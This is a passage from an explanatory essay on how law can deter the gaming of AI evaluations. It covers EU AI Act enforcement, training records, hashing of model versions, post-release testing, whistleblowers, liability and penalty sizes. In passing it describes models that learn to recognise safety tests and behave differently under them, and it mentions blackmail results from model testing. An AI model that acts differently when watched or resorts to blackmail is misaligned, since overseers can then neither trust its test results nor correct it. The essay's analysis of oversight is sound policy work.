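Negligence seems a better standard. A builder would be responsible for a difference if it knew about it, or would have found it with reasonable checks, and failed to fix or report it. Ferrara's distinction between two degrees of emergence could help a court apply this standard. In weak emergence, the builder's training choices shaped the behaviour. A builder that trains a model on thousands of scenarios resembling a safety test should expect the model to learn to recognise such tests, and should check whether it has. But courts often judge what is reasonable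 by what other companies do, so if nobody in the industry checks, the standard could be very low.

### The European Commission's powers

Existing AI laws rely more on documents and access than on bans. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

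Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a company that refuses access to its model or supplies misleading information. The Commission can therefore punish a refusal without first proving what the company was hiding.

The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to test their most capable models rigorously, which includes keeping test data out of training, and to try to bring out a model's full abilities and reduce the risk that it deceives its testers. These commitments address several kinds of gaming, but a company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show compliance another way.

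### Training records and earlier versions

The AI Act also requires companies to publish a summary of their training content. The summary describes where the content came from, such as public datasets and websites, but doesn't have to identify material that resembles a test. A stronger rule could require companies to list every test whose results influenced the training and describe any training material that resembles those tests.

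A dishonest builder could still describe its test-like scenarios as general training for agents, or buy them from a contractor without asking how they were made. It could also leave out tests it had used only to choose between trial versions. Outsiders could not detect this, so inspectors would need the underlying records.

The most useful records would be a log of every test run and saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of training. Inspectors could then give both copies the known benchmark and a new test of the same skill, a comparison that usually only the builder can make. Storage is cheap. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so storing 50 copies would cost about $2,000 a month at $20 per terabyte. Theft is a more serious concern, because each extra copy would also have to be protected.

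A builder can evade inspection by deleting records or never creating them. The law could require builders to keep records for a set period, and require regulators to disregard any score whose records are missing. Builders could also swap in a doctored copy before an inspection. To prevent this, each builder could send the regulator a *cryptographic hash* of every version as soon as it is saved. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. Inspectors could later compute the hash of the copy they were given and check that it matches the one the builder sent. This wouldn't reveal a version that the builder had never registered.

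### Testing after release

Regulators can test a released model without the builder's help by buying access like any other customer. But the builder runs the model on its own servers, so it can replace the model overnight or send accounts it suspects of testing to a version that behaves better. A regulator that finds a fault may not be able to reproduce it the next day. To find out which version it had tested, the regulator would need the power to inspect the server logs.

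Rare faults are also hard for outsiders to find. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A large company logs that many every day, so it is far better placed to notice the fault.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and to publish how they manage severe risks. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The 72 hours start only when the company learns of an incident, so a company that avoids looking may have little to report. To prevent this, the law would also have to require companies to monitor for incidents.

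### Employees, courts and advertising

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its records. The EU's protections for whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, bars large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks or violations of the law. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing such risks, but not outside contractors. An inflated coding score would rarely qualify as a catastrophic risk.

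A company can make reporting less likely by dividing the work so that few people see all of it. It can also use contracts to frighten people, even if a court wouldn't enforce them. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. Whistleblowers also can't report a problem that nobody has noticed. In the imaginary team that dropped one scenario and reran three others, everyone thought the result was fair.

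Liability gives people who have been harmed a reason to investigate. A new EU directive on defective products, including software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective. This puts companies that withhold evidence at a disadvantage, as the proposed rule on missing training records would.

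But lawsuits work only when someone can identify the harm and connect it to the product. The directive lets individuals claim compensation for injuries and property damage, so a business that bought a disappointing model because of a gamed benchmark would have to rely on its contract. Liability also can't fully deter a company from risking more harm than it could pay for. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of harm, its owners lose at most $10 billion.

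Laws on misleading advertising apply even if no one has been injured. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing on general text found 53% accuracy. The company had trained the detector on academic writing but sold it for much wider use, so the commission ordered it to stop making claims without reliable evidence.

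A careful builder can avoid this by making only true statements. Maverick's Chatbot Arena score was real, and Meta did say which version had earned it, so a regulator would have to argue that the overall impression misled people. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. This exception protects honest mistakes and may also protect much of the motivated reasoning that inflates results.

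### How large the penalties are

Penalties for cars grow with the number sold, while some of the new AI laws have fixed limits.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| US emissions law, 2016 rates | $37,500 per car | $18.75 billion for 500,000 cars |
| EU vehicle rules since 2020 | €30,000 per car | €15 billion for 500,000 cars |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million for turnover of €20 billion |
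| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% of revenue of $20 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.015% of revenue of $20 billion, for a later violation |

These are maximum fines, and regulators usually settle for less. The expected fine is lower still because a violation may go undetected. If the Commission catches one violation in ten, a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €60 million, which a large company might accept for a successful launch. The power to withdraw a model is probably a stronger deterrent. In New York and California, the publicity may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

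### Mandatory rules for AI companions

Birch doubts that the makers of AI companions will do enough by themselves to stop users from mistaking role-play for human-like consciousness. A company that limits its chatbot's ability to form relationships could lose users to rivals that don't, so he thinks governments may have to step in. Among other things, he suggests requiring chatbots to train each user before any long-term interaction. He also argues that these companies, like drug makers, should have to prove their products safe.

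*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"* objects that Birch hasn't established how serious the harm is. Drug companies have to prove safety partly because patients can't judge a drug for themselves, whereas most users may be able to tell whether a chatbot is good for them. The reply compares AI companions to pets: some owners may imagine that a pet understands them like a person and neglect their friends, but few people would make pet shops prove that this won't happen. Rules could also restrict useful services, such as cheap therapy and medical advice.

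The objection about evidence is good, but the comparison with pets is less convincing. As the author concedes, pets can't persuade people as chatbots can, and no company adjusts a pet's behaviour to keep its owner paying. Users who wrongly believe that their companion is conscious are also least able to judge the risk of that belief. Governments could start by making companies give independent researchers data on how companions affect their users, and decide on stricter rules afterwards.

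Mandatory notices would be easy to evade. According to the reply, users are likely to dismiss the training as legal boilerplate. A companion could also tell its user a minute later that the company had forced it to say those things. California already requires companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when a reasonable user might think otherwise. That doesn't address Birch's concern, since a user can know that a companion is a machine and still believe it has feelings.

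### What strict rules cost honest builders

A regulator that checks for defeat devices will sometimes accuse honest developers. Suppose it tests each model for all five of Ferrara's cues and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each. If the checks are independent, 23% of models without a defeat device will fail at least one. Accepting only a 1% risk on each lowers that to 5%, but detecting a drop from 70% to 65% as reliably as before would then take about 2,050 questions under each condition instead of nearly 1,400. A failed check should therefore lead to a second, independent test before any penalty.

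Vague rules are also harder on developers that try to follow them. In the dispute over diesel trucks, industry representatives said truckers and parts makers needed clearer and more workable rules (Reichley 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*). A ban on training that "resembles a test" would be far vaguer. It could stop a developer from repairing a fault that a safety test found, or from teaching a model ordinary arithmetic. Requiring developers to disclose such training would avoid most of this harm, because they could still do it.

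Paperwork burdens small companies most. If keeping records and answering inspectors costs $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $20 million. New York and California apply their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. This spares most small companies, but it could also exempt a new developer with a powerful model and few customers.

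Penalties can also discourage developers from looking for faults. Anthropic published its blackmail results voluntarily, and might not have run the tests if a bad result could have led to a fine. Regulators could promise not to penalise a developer for a fault that it finds, reports promptly and works to fix, and keep the heaviest fines for hiding results or falsifying records. The promise would need a limit, because otherwise a developer could report a dangerous fault and keep selling the model.
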